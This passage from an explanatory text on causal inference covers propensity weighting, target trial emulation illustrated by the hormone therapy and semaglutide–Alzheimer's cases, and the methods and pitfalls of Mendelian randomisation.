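In the hospital, 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones got the drug.

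| Patients | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe, drug | 400 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 150 |
| Mild, drug | 100 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 500 | 25 |
| Severe, no drug | 100 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 500 | 200 |
| Mild, no drug | 400 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 50 |

After weighting, each treatment group contains equal numbers of severe and mild patients, as it would if the doctors had assigned the drug by coin toss. The death rates are 17.5% with the drug and 25% without it, the same as the adjustment formula gave.

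Inverse weights become unstable when some patients are very unlikely to get a treatment. A patient who got the drug despite having only a 1% chance of getting it counts as 100 people, so that one patient's death can dominate the result. Charpignon instead uses overlap weights, which equal each patient's estimated chance of getting the treatment they did not get: 1 − e(z) for treated patients and e(z) for untreated ones. These weights never exceed 1, and they give the most influence to patients who could easily have received either drug. The result then applies mainly to those patients, who may be the ones doctors most need it for.

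### The dispute over hormones and the heart

By the 1990s, many doctors believed that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease after menopause. Much of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which sent questionnaires to American nurses every two years. In 2000, Grodstein, Manson and colleagues reported on 70,533 of these nurses in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*. Those currently taking hormones had a 39% lower risk of heart attack or death from coronary disease than those who had never taken them, after adjustment for smoking, weight, blood pressure and other factors.

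The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested the belief by randomly assigning 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The trial stopped early, after an average of 5.2 years, because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease* (Manson, Hsia and colleagues, 2003) reports a hazard ratio for coronary disease of 1.24, with 39 cases a year per 10,000 women on hormones and 33 per 10,000 on placebo. In the first year the hazard ratio was 1.81.

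The nurses' data were poorly suited to detecting early harm. Grodstein and colleagues classified each woman by the hormone use she had reported at the start of a two-year period. If she began hormones a month later and had a heart attack within the year, they counted it as a heart attack in a non-user.

In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalysed the same cohort as a sequence of trials. They compared eligible women who started oestrogen plus progestin with eligible women who did not.

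| Analysis | Comparison | Hazard ratio or relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses, original | Current users and never users | 0.61 (0.52–0.71) |
| Randomised trial, first year | Hormones and placebo | 1.81 (1.09–3.01) |
| Randomised trial, whole period | Hormones and placebo | 1.24 (1.00–1.54) |
| Nurses, re-analysis, first two years | Starters and non-starters | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) |
| Nurses, re-analysis, whole period | Starters and non-starters | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |

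The apparent protection disappeared, and the estimate for the first two years suggested harm, although its confidence interval includes no harm. The estimate for the whole period is still lower than the trial's. Hernán, Alonso and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to differences in length of follow-up and time since menopause. Among women within ten years of menopause, the hazard ratio was 0.84 in the re-analysis and 0.89 in the trial, and it was higher among older women in both. However, Manson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between these groups in the trial.

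Many women in both studies stopped taking their tablets, which makes any effect look smaller. When the researchers adjusted for this in the nurses' data, the hazard ratio for the first two years rose to 1.61. I.M. Matters' *Combination hormones for menopause don't reduce CHD risk* (2010) reports a hazard ratio of 2.36 for continuous use over the same period, from a similar analysis of the trial.

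Missing the early heart attacks cannot explain the whole dispute. Leaving out the trial's first year lowers the crude excess of coronary disease in the hormone group from about 20% to about 10%, which is still far from a 39% reduction. The original study probably also had more confounding, because women who stay on a treatment for years tend to be those who remain well. The re-analysis used the same nurses and questionnaires, so it still lacked anything the questionnaires left out, yet the protection disappeared. The choice of comparison therefore seems to have determined how much confounding there was to adjust for.

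The disagreement also appeared outside the study of nurses. The Women's Health Initiative followed, in addition to its trial participants, women who chose for themselves whether to take hormones. *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease*, by Prentice, Langer and colleagues, reports that hazard ratios in this group were 39% to 48% lower than in the trial.

### What a good design cannot supply

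An emulation estimates a treatment effect only if three assumptions hold. Let Y₁ be the outcome a patient would have with the treatment and Y₀ the outcome the same patient would have without it.

No unmeasured confounding: (Y₁, Y₀) is independent of X, given Z

Positivity: 0 < P(X = 1 | Z = z) < 1 for every kind of patient z

Consistency: Y = Y₁ for patients who got the treatment, and Y = Y₀ for those who did not

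The first line means that among patients with the same recorded confounders, those who got the treatment started with the same prospects as those who did not. Positivity requires that every kind of patient had some chance of getting either option. Consistency requires the treatment to be defined clearly enough that the recorded outcomes are the ones it would produce. A study of "hormone therapy" that mixed tablets, patches and different doses would leave it unclear what a woman should take to get the average result.

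Researchers can check positivity in the data and define their treatments more narrowly, but they cannot confirm that they have measured every confounder. In the invented hospital without a record of severity, even an emulation with a perfect time zero would make the drug look harmful. Researchers can correct a bad design by reanalysing the same records, but they need new data to adjust for a missing confounder. For this reason, Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation", which may suggest a closer likeness to a randomised trial than records can achieve.

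Negative controls can reveal hidden bias. A negative control is an outcome known to be unaffected by the treatment, or an exposure known not to affect the outcome. Hernán and Robins suggest pneumonia or brain cancer as control outcomes for hormone therapy. If women on hormones also had much less pneumonia, they were probably healthier or wealthier to begin with, and the same difference could distort the results for breast cancer. Another check is to emulate the reverse trial, in which women stop taking hormones. If both starting and stopping seemed to lower the risk, at least one comparison would have to be biased.

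A reassuring result from a control-outcome check is weaker evidence than an alarming one, because a control outcome reveals a confounder only if the confounder affects it too. In a sildenafil study, for example, using pneumonia as the control outcome might reveal differences in general health but not the loss of sexual interest that can precede an Alzheimer's diagnosis.

### What researchers are now asked to report

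Readers can judge these assumptions only if a study states them, and many emulations have left out key parts of their protocols. In September 2025, *JAMA* and *BMJ* published the TARGET statement, a 21-item checklist for reporting such studies. In *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, Cashin, Hansford and colleagues describe how they developed it from a review of published emulations, a survey and meeting of experts, and a pilot with 108 people.

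Under the checklist, researchers should describe the target trial and its emulation part by part, much as Hernán and Robins do in their table, and explain where the records fell short. They should name the confounders they adjusted for, justify the choice, and report how many patients were assessed, how many were eligible and how many were placed in each group. They should also give absolute risks as well as ratios, and test how much the results depend on their assumptions. The abstract should make clear that nobody was randomised. Cashin and colleagues advise against the phrase "emulated trial" because readers could think it means a real trial.

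Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference* that *PLOS Medicine* now asks for the checklist with new submissions of this kind. Cashin and colleagues did not design it to measure quality, and a study can report all 21 items and still omit an important confounder.

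## How well do emulated trials predict real ones?

Researchers can check target-trial emulation by emulating randomised trials whose results they already know. A team based at Harvard did this for 32 drug trials in the RCT-DUPLICATE project, using American insurance claims. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. The team compared people who were newly starting the drugs, matched them on more than 100 characteristics, and registered each protocol before looking at patients' outcomes. It picked trials that claims data seemed able to reproduce, so the conditions for the test were favourable.

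The correlation between the trials' estimates and the emulated ones was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In 66% of the pairs, the emulated estimate fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval. In 75%, chance could explain the gap between the two estimates, meaning that z was between −1.96 and 1.96:

z = (log of trial estimate − log of emulated estimate) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

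Here SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two logs.

All three measures can make emulation look more accurate than it is. A small trial has such a wide interval that almost any emulation would agree with it. A few extreme results can also raise the correlation, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.86 when one or two pairs were left out. The size of the differences between emulated and trial results is more useful for deciding whether to trust a new emulation. The emulated estimates were about right on average, but the 95% range of the differences extended to a factor of almost 1.5 in either direction. An emulated hazard ratio of 0.80 could therefore correspond to a trial result from about 0.55 to 1.18.

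Some of that spread comes from the trials themselves. Two trials of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, one for clots in the leg veins and one for clots in the lungs, had nearly identical designs but gave ratios of 0.68 and 1.12. Their emulations gave 0.75 and 0.67.

### Where the emulations missed

The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials whose designs the team could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The team defined "close" only after the main analysis, so this split is weaker evidence than the overall result, but the reasons for the failures are plausible.

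In one trial of inhalers for chronic lung disease, many patients had to stop their usual treatment on the day of randomisation, which can itself cause flare-ups. Patients in ordinary care rarely stop treatment like that, so the emulation measured the inhalers' effect under different conditions. The trial's ratio was 0.85 and the emulation's was 1.13, which are effects in opposite directions. In three heart trials, patients started the drug in hospital. Insurance claims don't record drugs given there, so the emulations began at discharge and missed the early benefit.

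Ten trials used a placebo, which insurance records don't contain. The team substituted people starting another drug that should not affect the outcome. For saxagliptin, a diabetes drug, the substitute was an older and much cheaper class of drugs. The trial found no effect on cardiovascular events, with a hazard ratio of 1.00. The emulation gave 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86), falsely suggesting a clear benefit. Before adjustment the hazard ratio was 0.65, so matching on more than 100 characteristics removed only about half of the false benefit. Emulations of two similar diabetes drugs also made them look protective. The team had expected this, because wealth influences who gets a newer drug and claims data record wealth poorly.

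### Later benchmarks

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 106 pairs of emulated and real trials from 49 studies, including most of the pairs in RCT-DUPLICATE. Agreement was lower in this wider collection than in RCT-DUPLICATE.

| Pairs | Number | Correlation | Emulated estimate within trial's interval | Gap explicable by chance |
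|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 66% | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, closely copied | 16 | 0.93 | 88% | 88% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 69% | 79% |
| 2026 review, closely copied | 62 | 0.83 | 79% | 87% |

Emulated trials produced ratios for major cardiovascular events that were 9% lower on average than those from the real trials, and 11% lower when the emulations used insurance claims. Lower ratios tend to make a drug look more protective than it is.

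It is less clear whether anyone can predict which emulations will succeed. *Design differences explain variation in results*, a reanalysis of RCT-DUPLICATE by Heyard and colleagues, traced much of the disagreement to three features: treatment that starts in hospital, existing treatment that stops at randomisation, and drugs that act slowly. But in the larger review, the best combination of features explained only about 10% of the variation. Another group used data from an American cancer registry to try to reproduce 141 cancer trials. Its hazard ratios agreed with the trials' in 56% to 70% of the analyses, and it found no trial feature that predicted agreement.

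Researchers ran nearly all of these emulations after the trial had reported. Knowing the answer, they may unintentionally favour the analysis that reproduces it, or leave a failed emulation unpublished. Only 17 of the 49 studies in the review had a public protocol. RCT-DUPLICATE predicted two trials before their results were known, and both predictions agreed with the results. However, neither trial found a clear difference between its drugs, and the interval in one was so wide (0.59 to 2.79) that almost any prediction would have fallen within it. Wang, Tang and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 16 comparisons in which the study of patient records came before the trial. Those studies, which mostly used older designs, markedly overestimated the treatments' effects on mortality.

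### Semaglutide and Alzheimer's disease

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a genuine forecast in *Associations of semaglutide with first-time diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease*, which emulated seven trials using American health records covering 1,094,761 eligible patients with type 2 diabetes. Semaglutide, sold for diabetes as Ozempic, is a GLP-1 receptor agonist, a drug that imitates a gut hormone. Each emulated trial compared people starting semaglutide with people starting another type of diabetes drug, matched on more than 50 variables. Over three years, the 17,104 people who started semaglutide had 40% to 70% fewer first diagnoses of Alzheimer's than the matched groups.

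By then, two large trials of semaglutide in people who already had Alzheimer's were under way. *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)* (2026) reports on these trials, evoke and evoke+, which randomly assigned 3,808 people to a daily semaglutide pill or a placebo. All had mild symptoms and confirmed amyloid in the brain, and their average age was 72. The main measure was an 18-point dementia scale, on which higher scores are worse, that the mirodenafil trial had used.

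| Trial | Worsening in two years, semaglutide | Worsening, placebo | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| evoke | 2.3 | 2.3 | −0.08 (−0.35 to 0.20) |
| evoke+ | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.10 (−0.17 to 0.38) |

The intervals are narrow enough to rule out a useful benefit. Even the most favourable end of evoke's interval, 0.35 points, is only about 15% of the decline on placebo, whereas the newest Alzheimer's drugs slow decline by about 30%. According to Science News' *GLP-1 drugs failed to slow Alzheimer's in two big clinical trials*, some markers of the disease improved slightly in a subset of patients, but without any clinical benefit. The neurologist Reisa Sperling told the magazine that the trials were very well run and the results were clear.

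### Bias or a different question?

The trials tested whether semaglutide slows Alzheimer's in people who have it. The emulations examined whether it prevents a first diagnosis in people with diabetes, whose average age was 58. A drug could prevent Alzheimer's without slowing it once diagnosed, for instance by improving blood sugar and blood vessels over many years, so the trials do not directly refute the emulations. But the emulations' results contain several signs of bias.

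The clearest is that the curves showing how many people in each group had been diagnosed began to separate within 30 days. Wang, Wang and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of potentially lasting benefit, but *R WE ready for reimbursement*, a 2026 commentary on the case, attributes it to probable confounding. Alzheimer's develops over many years, so anyone diagnosed within a month already had the disease when they started the drug. An early gap is suspicious only when the treatment could not work that fast. Antibiotics, for example, can save lives within days. Confounding can also build up slowly, so the lack of an early gap does not rule it out.

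If semaglutide caused this early gap, it must have helped people who already had Alzheimer's, but the evoke trials found no such effect. Prevention could explain only the later part of the gap.

Weight loss may explain the early gap, since it often precedes a dementia diagnosis and doctors have little reason to prescribe a drug that causes weight loss to patients who are already losing weight.

early Alzheimer's → weight loss → no semaglutide

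The matching variables included obesity but not recent weight loss. The researchers excluded people with an Alzheimer's diagnosis but not those with other dementia diagnoses. After matching, about 51 people in each group (0.3%) had a record of unspecified dementia. The study reported a 0.16% three-year risk of Alzheimer's, or about 27 diagnoses in a group that size. Some of those first diagnoses may have been more specific labels for dementia that a doctor had already recorded.

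The result also depended heavily on the comparison drug. The hazard ratio was 0.33 against insulin and 0.31 against sulfonylureas, which are old, cheap tablets, but 0.59 against other GLP-1 drugs. Doctors often turn to insulin when diabetes is advanced, and advanced diabetes raises the risk of dementia. The saxagliptin emulation had gone wrong in a similar way, by comparing a newer drug with an older, cheaper one. The pattern is not conclusive evidence of confounding, because the difference would also be smaller against other GLP-1 drugs if they all protected the brain.

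Other teams compared the whole GLP-1 class with different drugs. Tang and colleagues used health records from the south-eastern United States in *GLP 1RA and SGLT2i Medications for Type 2 Diabetes* (2025). Inoue and colleagues (2025) used records from Medicare, the American insurance scheme for older people, with DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of diabetes tablet, as the active comparator. *R WE ready for reimbursement* gives both teams' figures. Wu, Alkabbani and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison in British records in *Comparative dementia risk with GLP1 receptor agonists, SGLT2 inhibitors, or DPP4 inhibitors*. They left out the first year after each patient started treatment to limit reverse causation.

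| Emulation | Compared with | Outcome | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Insulin | Alzheimer's | 0.33 (0.21–0.51) |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | Other GLP-1 drugs | Alzheimer's | 0.59 (0.37–0.95) |
| Tang and colleagues | Other second-line diabetes drugs | Alzheimer's and related dementias | 0.67 (0.47–0.96) |
| Inoue and colleagues | DPP-4 inhibitors | Dementia | 0.83 (0.61–1.05) |
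| Wu and colleagues | DPP-4 inhibitors | Dementia | 0.95 (0.87–1.04) |

Tang and colleagues also studied SGLT2 inhibitors, which lower blood sugar by an unrelated mechanism. These drugs looked at least as protective, with a hazard ratio of 0.57, and a direct comparison found no difference between the two classes (0.97). Either both classes prevent dementia, or doctors tend to prescribe both to patients who were already less likely to develop it.

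The Medicare result is too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a reduction of more than a third. The British result is more precise, and makes it unlikely that starting a GLP-1 drug reduces risk by more than about 13%. But many patients stop taking these drugs, which dilutes any effect. Among people who kept taking them, Wu and colleagues found a 21% lower risk (hazard ratio 0.79, 0.64 to 0.97). That might be the drugs' real effect, or it might arise because people whose memory is failing are more likely to stop treatment.

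The best evidence on whether GLP-1 drugs prevent dementia comes from randomised trials designed for another purpose. Nørgaard and colleagues (2022) pooled three trials of the drugs for diabetes, with 15,820 patients. Fifteen people on the drugs developed dementia, compared with 32 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 0.47 (0.25 to 0.86). However, the trials recorded dementia only as an adverse event, and there were only 47 cases.

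A reduction of 40% to 70% is therefore hard to believe, but a smaller preventive effect remains possible. Testing for one would be expensive. Wang, Wang and colleagues report a three-year risk of 0.33% among patients aged 60 and over, so even a trial of 30,000 people would record only about 100 diagnoses in that time.

### Emulating trials for every drug

Once researchers have written the code for one emulation, they can run it for every drug in a database. An American team emulated 100 trials for each of more than 4,300 drugs, looking for any that might prevent Alzheimer's in people with mild cognitive impairment. Half of each drug's trials compared it with randomly chosen drugs and half with drugs of the same class. The team analysed further only those drugs with at least 500 users, which left 66 in a Florida health-record database and 246 in MarketScan, an insurance database.

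The team also tested whether deep learning improves propensity scores. It compared logistic regression with three more complex models, including a neural network that processes each patient's history in order. The complex models did not make the groups more alike, and logistic regression generally did best. Developers usually select a model by how well it predicts new data, which here means predicting who gets the drug. But a variable can help predict a prescription without affecting the disease, and adjusting for such a variable removes no confounding. A model that predicted every prescription perfectly would leave no comparable patients. All four kinds of model did better when the team took account of how well each model balanced the groups.

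Five drugs were associated with less Alzheimer's in both databases: atorvastatin for cholesterol, gabapentin for seizures and pain, fluticasone for asthma and allergies, and two stomach-acid drugs, omeprazole and pantoprazole. The sildenafil team dropped lansoprazole, which is in the same class as those two stomach-acid drugs, because it might increase the risk of dementia. Some results depended heavily on the data. The antidepressant escitalopram had a hazard ratio of 0.70 in Florida and 1.56 in MarketScan. In Florida, fluticasone looked protective when compared with randomly chosen drugs (0.84) but not when compared with drugs of its own class (1.02).

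*Critical evaluation of real-world evidence of repurposable medicines* (Tonegawa-Kuji, Karavani and colleagues, 2026) used MarketScan to study drugs already in Alzheimer's trials. Cheng, who led the sildenafil search, was one of the researchers. In people with mild cognitive impairment, 6 of 38 drugs were associated with fewer Alzheimer's diagnoses than drugs of the same class, as were 10 of 53 in people aged 70 or over. If none of the drugs worked and there was no bias, chance would produce about one such result in each group at the usual significance threshold.

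Chance alone doesn't seem to explain the results, but bias might. Two of the strongest results in people with mild cognitive impairment came from comparisons with escitalopram, where bupropion had a hazard ratio of 0.57 and venlafaxine 0.72. In the earlier screen of the same database, escitalopram users had a ratio of 1.56 compared with users of other drugs. A drug with no effect would therefore have a ratio of about 1 / 1.56 = 0.64 when compared with escitalopram. This check is rough because the two studies used different methods, but it suggests that bupropion and venlafaxine may look protective because escitalopram users fare badly. Doctors might prefer escitalopram for older patients who already show early signs of dementia.

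### Why strict thresholds and balanced groups are not enough

The usual protection against false positives in a large search is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests:

threshold for each test = 0.05 / number of tests

The large screen used a threshold of 0.00016, which is 0.05 divided by 312, the number of drugs analysed in the two databases combined. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5% if random variation is the only source of error.

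A biased result can pass any significance threshold if the database is large enough. Suppose a useless drug has a hazard ratio of 0.90 because its users are slightly healthier. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of the log hazard ratio is about 2 / √D, where D is the total number of diagnoses. With 400 diagnoses, z is about −1.1, and nobody would notice the drug. With 10,000, z is about −5.3, which easily passes the corrected threshold. Finding the same result in a second database is little reassurance if doctors in both tend to give the drug to healthier patients.

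Researchers usually check for confounding by comparing the groups after matching or weighting. For each variable they calculate a standardised difference:

(average in treated group − average in comparison group) / standard deviation

By convention, a variable is balanced if the difference is below 0.1. The large screen accepted an emulation if at most 2% of its 267 variables failed this test. But the test covers only variables recorded in the database, and a difference below 0.1 can still matter if the variable strongly predicts the disease.

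Suppose a useless drug has 10,000 users and a matched group of 10,000 non-users. Early memory problems affect 50 of the users and 100 of the non-users. Half of the people with memory problems are diagnosed with Alzheimer's within three years, compared with one in 1,000 of the others. That makes about 35 diagnoses among users and 60 among non-users, so the drug appears to prevent about 40% of cases. Even if the database had recorded the memory problems, the standardised difference between the groups would have been only 0.06, small enough for them to count as balanced.

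Control outcomes can also fail to reveal the problem. In RCT-DUPLICATE, 83% of the 35 control outcomes came out as expected. The saxagliptin emulation passed its control check, correctly finding that severe low blood sugar was rarer with the newer drug, but it still found a heart benefit that did not exist. Five of the six emulations with an unexpected control result agreed well with their trials.

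## How does Mendelian randomisation use genes to test a cause?

Matching and weighting can balance only the confounders that a database records. Mendelian randomisation instead compares people who differ in an exposure because of the genes they inherited. Everyone has two copies of most genes, one from each parent. A parent whose two copies differ passes one of them to each child at random. If one copy slightly raises cholesterol, each child has a 50% chance of inheriting it, whether or not the child later smokes or exercises. People who inherited that copy should therefore resemble those who did not, except in their cholesterol and whatever it affects.

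People inherit their versions of each gene by chance at conception, so a later illness cannot change them. Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Causal Biology*, trace the method to a 1986 proposal by Katan. People with low cholesterol seemed to get more cancer, but early tumours might have been lowering their cholesterol. Katan suggested looking at APOE, a gene that influences cholesterol from birth. If low cholesterol caused cancer, people with the cholesterol-lowering versions of the gene should get more cancer. Davey Smith and Ebrahim set out the method in full in 2003.

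Strictly, genetic variants are assigned at random only among children of the same parents. Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues (2023) say in *Guidelines for performing Mendelian randomization investigations* that random assignment is often a reasonable approximation in a large, well-mixed population too. In European populations, variants are no more strongly associated with many unrelated traits than chance would explain.

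### Three assumptions

A variant can test a cause if it is an instrument, a variable that shifts the exposure and has no other link to the outcome. The causal graph then looks like this:

variant → exposure → disease

exposure ← confounders → disease

The confounders may be unknown and unmeasured, because no arrow connects them to the variant. The graph contains three assumptions:

| Assumption | What the graph must show | How it could fail |
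|---|---|---|
| Relevance | An arrow from the variant to the exposure | The variant hardly changes cholesterol |
| Independence | No common cause of the variant and the disease | Both are more common in people of one ancestry |
| Exclusion | No route from the variant to the disease except through the exposure | The variant also raises blood pressure |

Researchers can verify only the first assumption from data, as Burgess, Woolf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Addressing the credibility crisis in Mendelian randomization*. They have to argue for the other two from biology and indirect checks, much as researchers emulating a trial have to argue that they have measured every confounder.

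A variant may be associated with many traits without breaking the third assumption. If it raises body weight, and weight raises blood pressure, then blood pressure is a later step on the same path. Pleiotropy, in which the variant affects the disease by a route other than the exposure, breaks the assumption.

### The ratio estimate

Suppose a variant raises an exposure by 0.2 standard deviations and the log-odds of a disease by 0.04. (The odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it.) If the whole effect on the disease passes through the exposure, then

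effect of the exposure = variant's effect on disease / variant's effect on exposure = 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.2

A rise of one standard deviation in the exposure therefore adds 0.2 to the log-odds, which gives an odds ratio of e^0.2, or about 1.22. The variant itself changes the exposure by only a fifth of a standard deviation, so this figure assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the exposure.

The division also magnifies random error. If the standard error of the 0.04 is 0.01, the standard error of the result is about 0.05, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is roughly 1.11 to 1.35. Most variants have small effects, so these studies need very large samples. In one British dataset, 21 variants chosen for their effect on vitamin D together explained 4.7% of the variation in its level.

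### Many variants, and what they can reveal

Combining variants improves precision. The usual method, inverse-variance weighting, averages the ratio estimates and gives more weight to the precise ones. Write βX for each variant's effect on the exposure, βY for its effect on the disease and SE for the standard error of βY. The combined estimate is

Σ (βX × βY / SE²) / Σ (βX² / SE²)

It is right if every variant is a valid instrument, or if the variants' side effects on the disease are as likely to be harmful as protective and so cancel out. Two other methods tolerate pleiotropy that does not cancel out, but each makes a different assumption.

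MR-Egger plots each variant's effect on the disease against its effect on the exposure and fits a straight line:

βY = a + θ × βX

The slope θ estimates the effect of the exposure, and the intercept a estimates the average side effect. Inverse-variance weighting fits the same line but sets the intercept to zero. MR-Egger allows every variant to have a side effect, but the size of the side effects must be unrelated to how strongly the variants shift the exposure. The weighted median takes the middle ratio estimate after weighting each by its precision. It allows large side effects of any kind, provided that valid variants carry more than half the weight.

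An invented example shows how differently the three behave. Five variants raise an exposure by 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 standard deviations, the exposure's true effect is 0.20, and there is no random error.

| Side effects on the disease | Inverse-variance weighted | MR-Egger | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.12 from the second variant only | 0.28 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
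| 0.03 from every variant | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| From every variant, in proportion to its effect on the exposure | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

One bad variant can make MR-Egger estimate an effect in the wrong direction. In the last row, all three methods give the same wrong answer. This could happen if the variants act on a confounder, such as appetite or a tendency to take risks, which changes both the exposure and the disease. Agreement between the methods is therefore reassuring only if that kind of pleiotropy is unlikely.

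Disagreement between variants can be a sign that some of them are not valid instruments. Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues compare two analyses of coronary heart disease. Eight variants that raise LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins lower, all gave similar estimates of its effect on the disease. Seventeen variants that predict C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, gave conflicting estimates, so at least some of them were not valid instruments for it.

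### Two studies that never met

The ratio requires only two numbers per variant, its effect on the exposure and its effect on the disease, and these can come from different people. A two-sample study takes each from a separate genetic survey. Consortia publish such results for millions of variants, so anyone with an internet connection can run an analysis, which has encouraged mass-produced papers.

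Both surveys must measure the effect of the same version of each variant. If one gives the effect per copy of the letter A and the other per copy of G, the ratio has the wrong sign. Such mix-ups have led to corrections and retractions. The populations must also be similar. Variants that make smokers smoke more may raise the risk of lung disease where smoking is common, but they can have little effect through smoking where hardly anyone smokes.

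### Variants that imitate a drug

Most drugs act on a protein, and a gene carries the instructions for making that protein. Variants in or near the gene may change how much of the protein the body makes or how well the protein works, much like a weak, lifelong dose of the drug. To study statins, researchers use variants near HMGCR, the gene for the enzyme that statins block. For semaglutide and similar drugs, they use variants near GLP1R.

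This design makes pleiotropy less likely than a search of the whole genome does, because the variants have a known connection to the target. But the variants can still mislead. Variants near IL6R, the gene for the receptor of the inflammatory protein interleukin-6, raise the amount of interleukin-6 in the blood but reduce its signalling. A company that looked only at the blood level would seek a drug that does the opposite of what is needed. A variant's effect can also differ between tissues, which was the weakness of the genetic study of sildenafil.

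Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together. One variant may alter the protein while its neighbour causes the disease, and each will then appear to be associated with both the protein and the disease. Colocalisation checks for this by comparing the protein's pattern of associations with the disease's across the whole region. If a single variant affects both, the two patterns should match.

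Variants in the APOE region are associated with both LDL cholesterol and Alzheimer's disease, so an analysis based on this region alone would suggest that cholesterol causes Alzheimer's. But colocalisation analysis found separate variants behind the two associations, and variants elsewhere in the genome that raise LDL cholesterol do not appear to raise the risk of Alzheimer's.

Colocalisation is often inconclusive when the association with the disease is weak. Even a match does not prove that the protein causes the disease, since one variant could affect both by separate routes. MR-Egger and the weighted median are also of little help here, because variants in the same region are likely to be all valid or all invalid.

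### Weak instruments

Even a fair lottery produces uneven groups when few people take part. In a small study, the people with a variant may happen to include more smokers, and if the variant has little effect on the exposure, that accident can outweigh it. Researchers measure the strength of an instrument with the F-statistic, which for a single variant is

F = (effect on exposure / standard error of that effect)²

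An F below 10 conventionally counts as weak. An effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 gives an F of only 4.

If both effects are estimated in the same people, the same chance error distorts both, and the estimate moves towards the ordinary confounded correlation. With two separate samples, it moves towards zero. Many large surveys share participants, so the bias falls somewhere in between.

Choosing variants because they passed a strict significance threshold creates a related problem called the winner's curse. Chance tends to exaggerate the measured effects of the variants that pass, which makes the bottom of the ratio too large and the estimated causal effect too small. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the variants in a third dataset.

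### Ancestry, parents and partners

In Europe, the genetic variants that let adults digest milk are more common further north, and so is milk drinking. Anything else that differs between north and south, such as sunlight or income, will therefore be associated with those variants. Researchers adjust for ancestry, but some of this association can remain.

Families create similar problems. A parent's genes can affect a child through the home as well as through inheritance. For instance, variants linked to education may also make parents more likely to read to their children. People also tend to choose partners like themselves, so variants that would otherwise be independent become correlated. Both problems are greatest for exposures that depend on social circumstances. Burgess, Woolf and colleagues consider air pollution unsuitable for the method because any variants that predict it probably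 reflect where people can afford to live.

MR-Egger and the weighted median do little to correct these biases, which tend to affect all the variants at once. Comparing siblings works better because they inherited their variants from the same parents. But siblings who inherited the same variants add no information, so these studies are often too imprecise to settle the question.

Ancestry also limits whom a result applies to. Genetic surveys often pick out variants that are merely inherited along with the ones that affect the exposure, and which variants are inherited together differs between populations. A variant that predicts an exposure well in Europeans may therefore predict it poorly, or not at all, in people of East Asian or African ancestry.

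### Survivors and patients

People inherit genetic variants at random at conception, but studies recruit them decades later. Someone who carries a variant for high cholesterol and is still alive at 85 has probably had other advantages. Survival is a collider here because both the variant and those advantages affect it, so among the very old the variant may seem to protect against diseases it doesn't affect.

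Studies of how a disease progresses have a similar problem because they include only people who already have the disease. This is called index-event bias. Suppose 1,000 people carry a variant and 1,000 do not, and half of each group smoke. Among those without the variant, 2% of non-smokers and 10% of smokers have a first heart attack. The variant raises each of these risks by eight percentage points but has no effect on second attacks. Among people who have had a first attack, 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have a second.

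| | First heart attacks | Smokers among these patients | Risk of a second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the variant | 60 | 83% | 27% |
| With the variant | 140 | 64% | 23% |

The variant appears to protect patients because those without it usually had another cause, such as smoking, for their first attack. This is a problem for drug development because many drugs are meant for people who are already ill. Genetic studies are usually more reliable about who gets a disease than about who gets worse.

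A variant can also be an instrument for the wrong thing. Early dementia causes weight loss, so a large enough survey of body weight may pick up variants that act on dementia first:

variant → dementia → weight loss

Using these variants as instruments for weight would bring back the reverse causation that the method is meant to avoid. One safeguard is to drop any variant more strongly associated with the disease than with the exposure. Another is to run the analysis in both directions, using different variants for each. For short-sightedness, this two-way test suggested that more years of education harm eyesight, not that short-sighted children stay in school longer.

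### A lifelong difference and a course of tablets

A variant usually shifts an exposure a little for a whole lifetime, whereas a drug may shift it a lot for a few years in late middle age. Hamilton, Hughes and colleagues (2024) report in *Non-linear Mendelian randomization* that genetic estimates of the effect of LDL cholesterol on heart attacks are about 40% larger than those from drug trials, presumably because the harm builds up over decades. Burgess, Davey Smith and colleagues therefore recommend using a genetic estimate mainly to test whether an effect exists and in which direction, not to predict what a drug would achieve.

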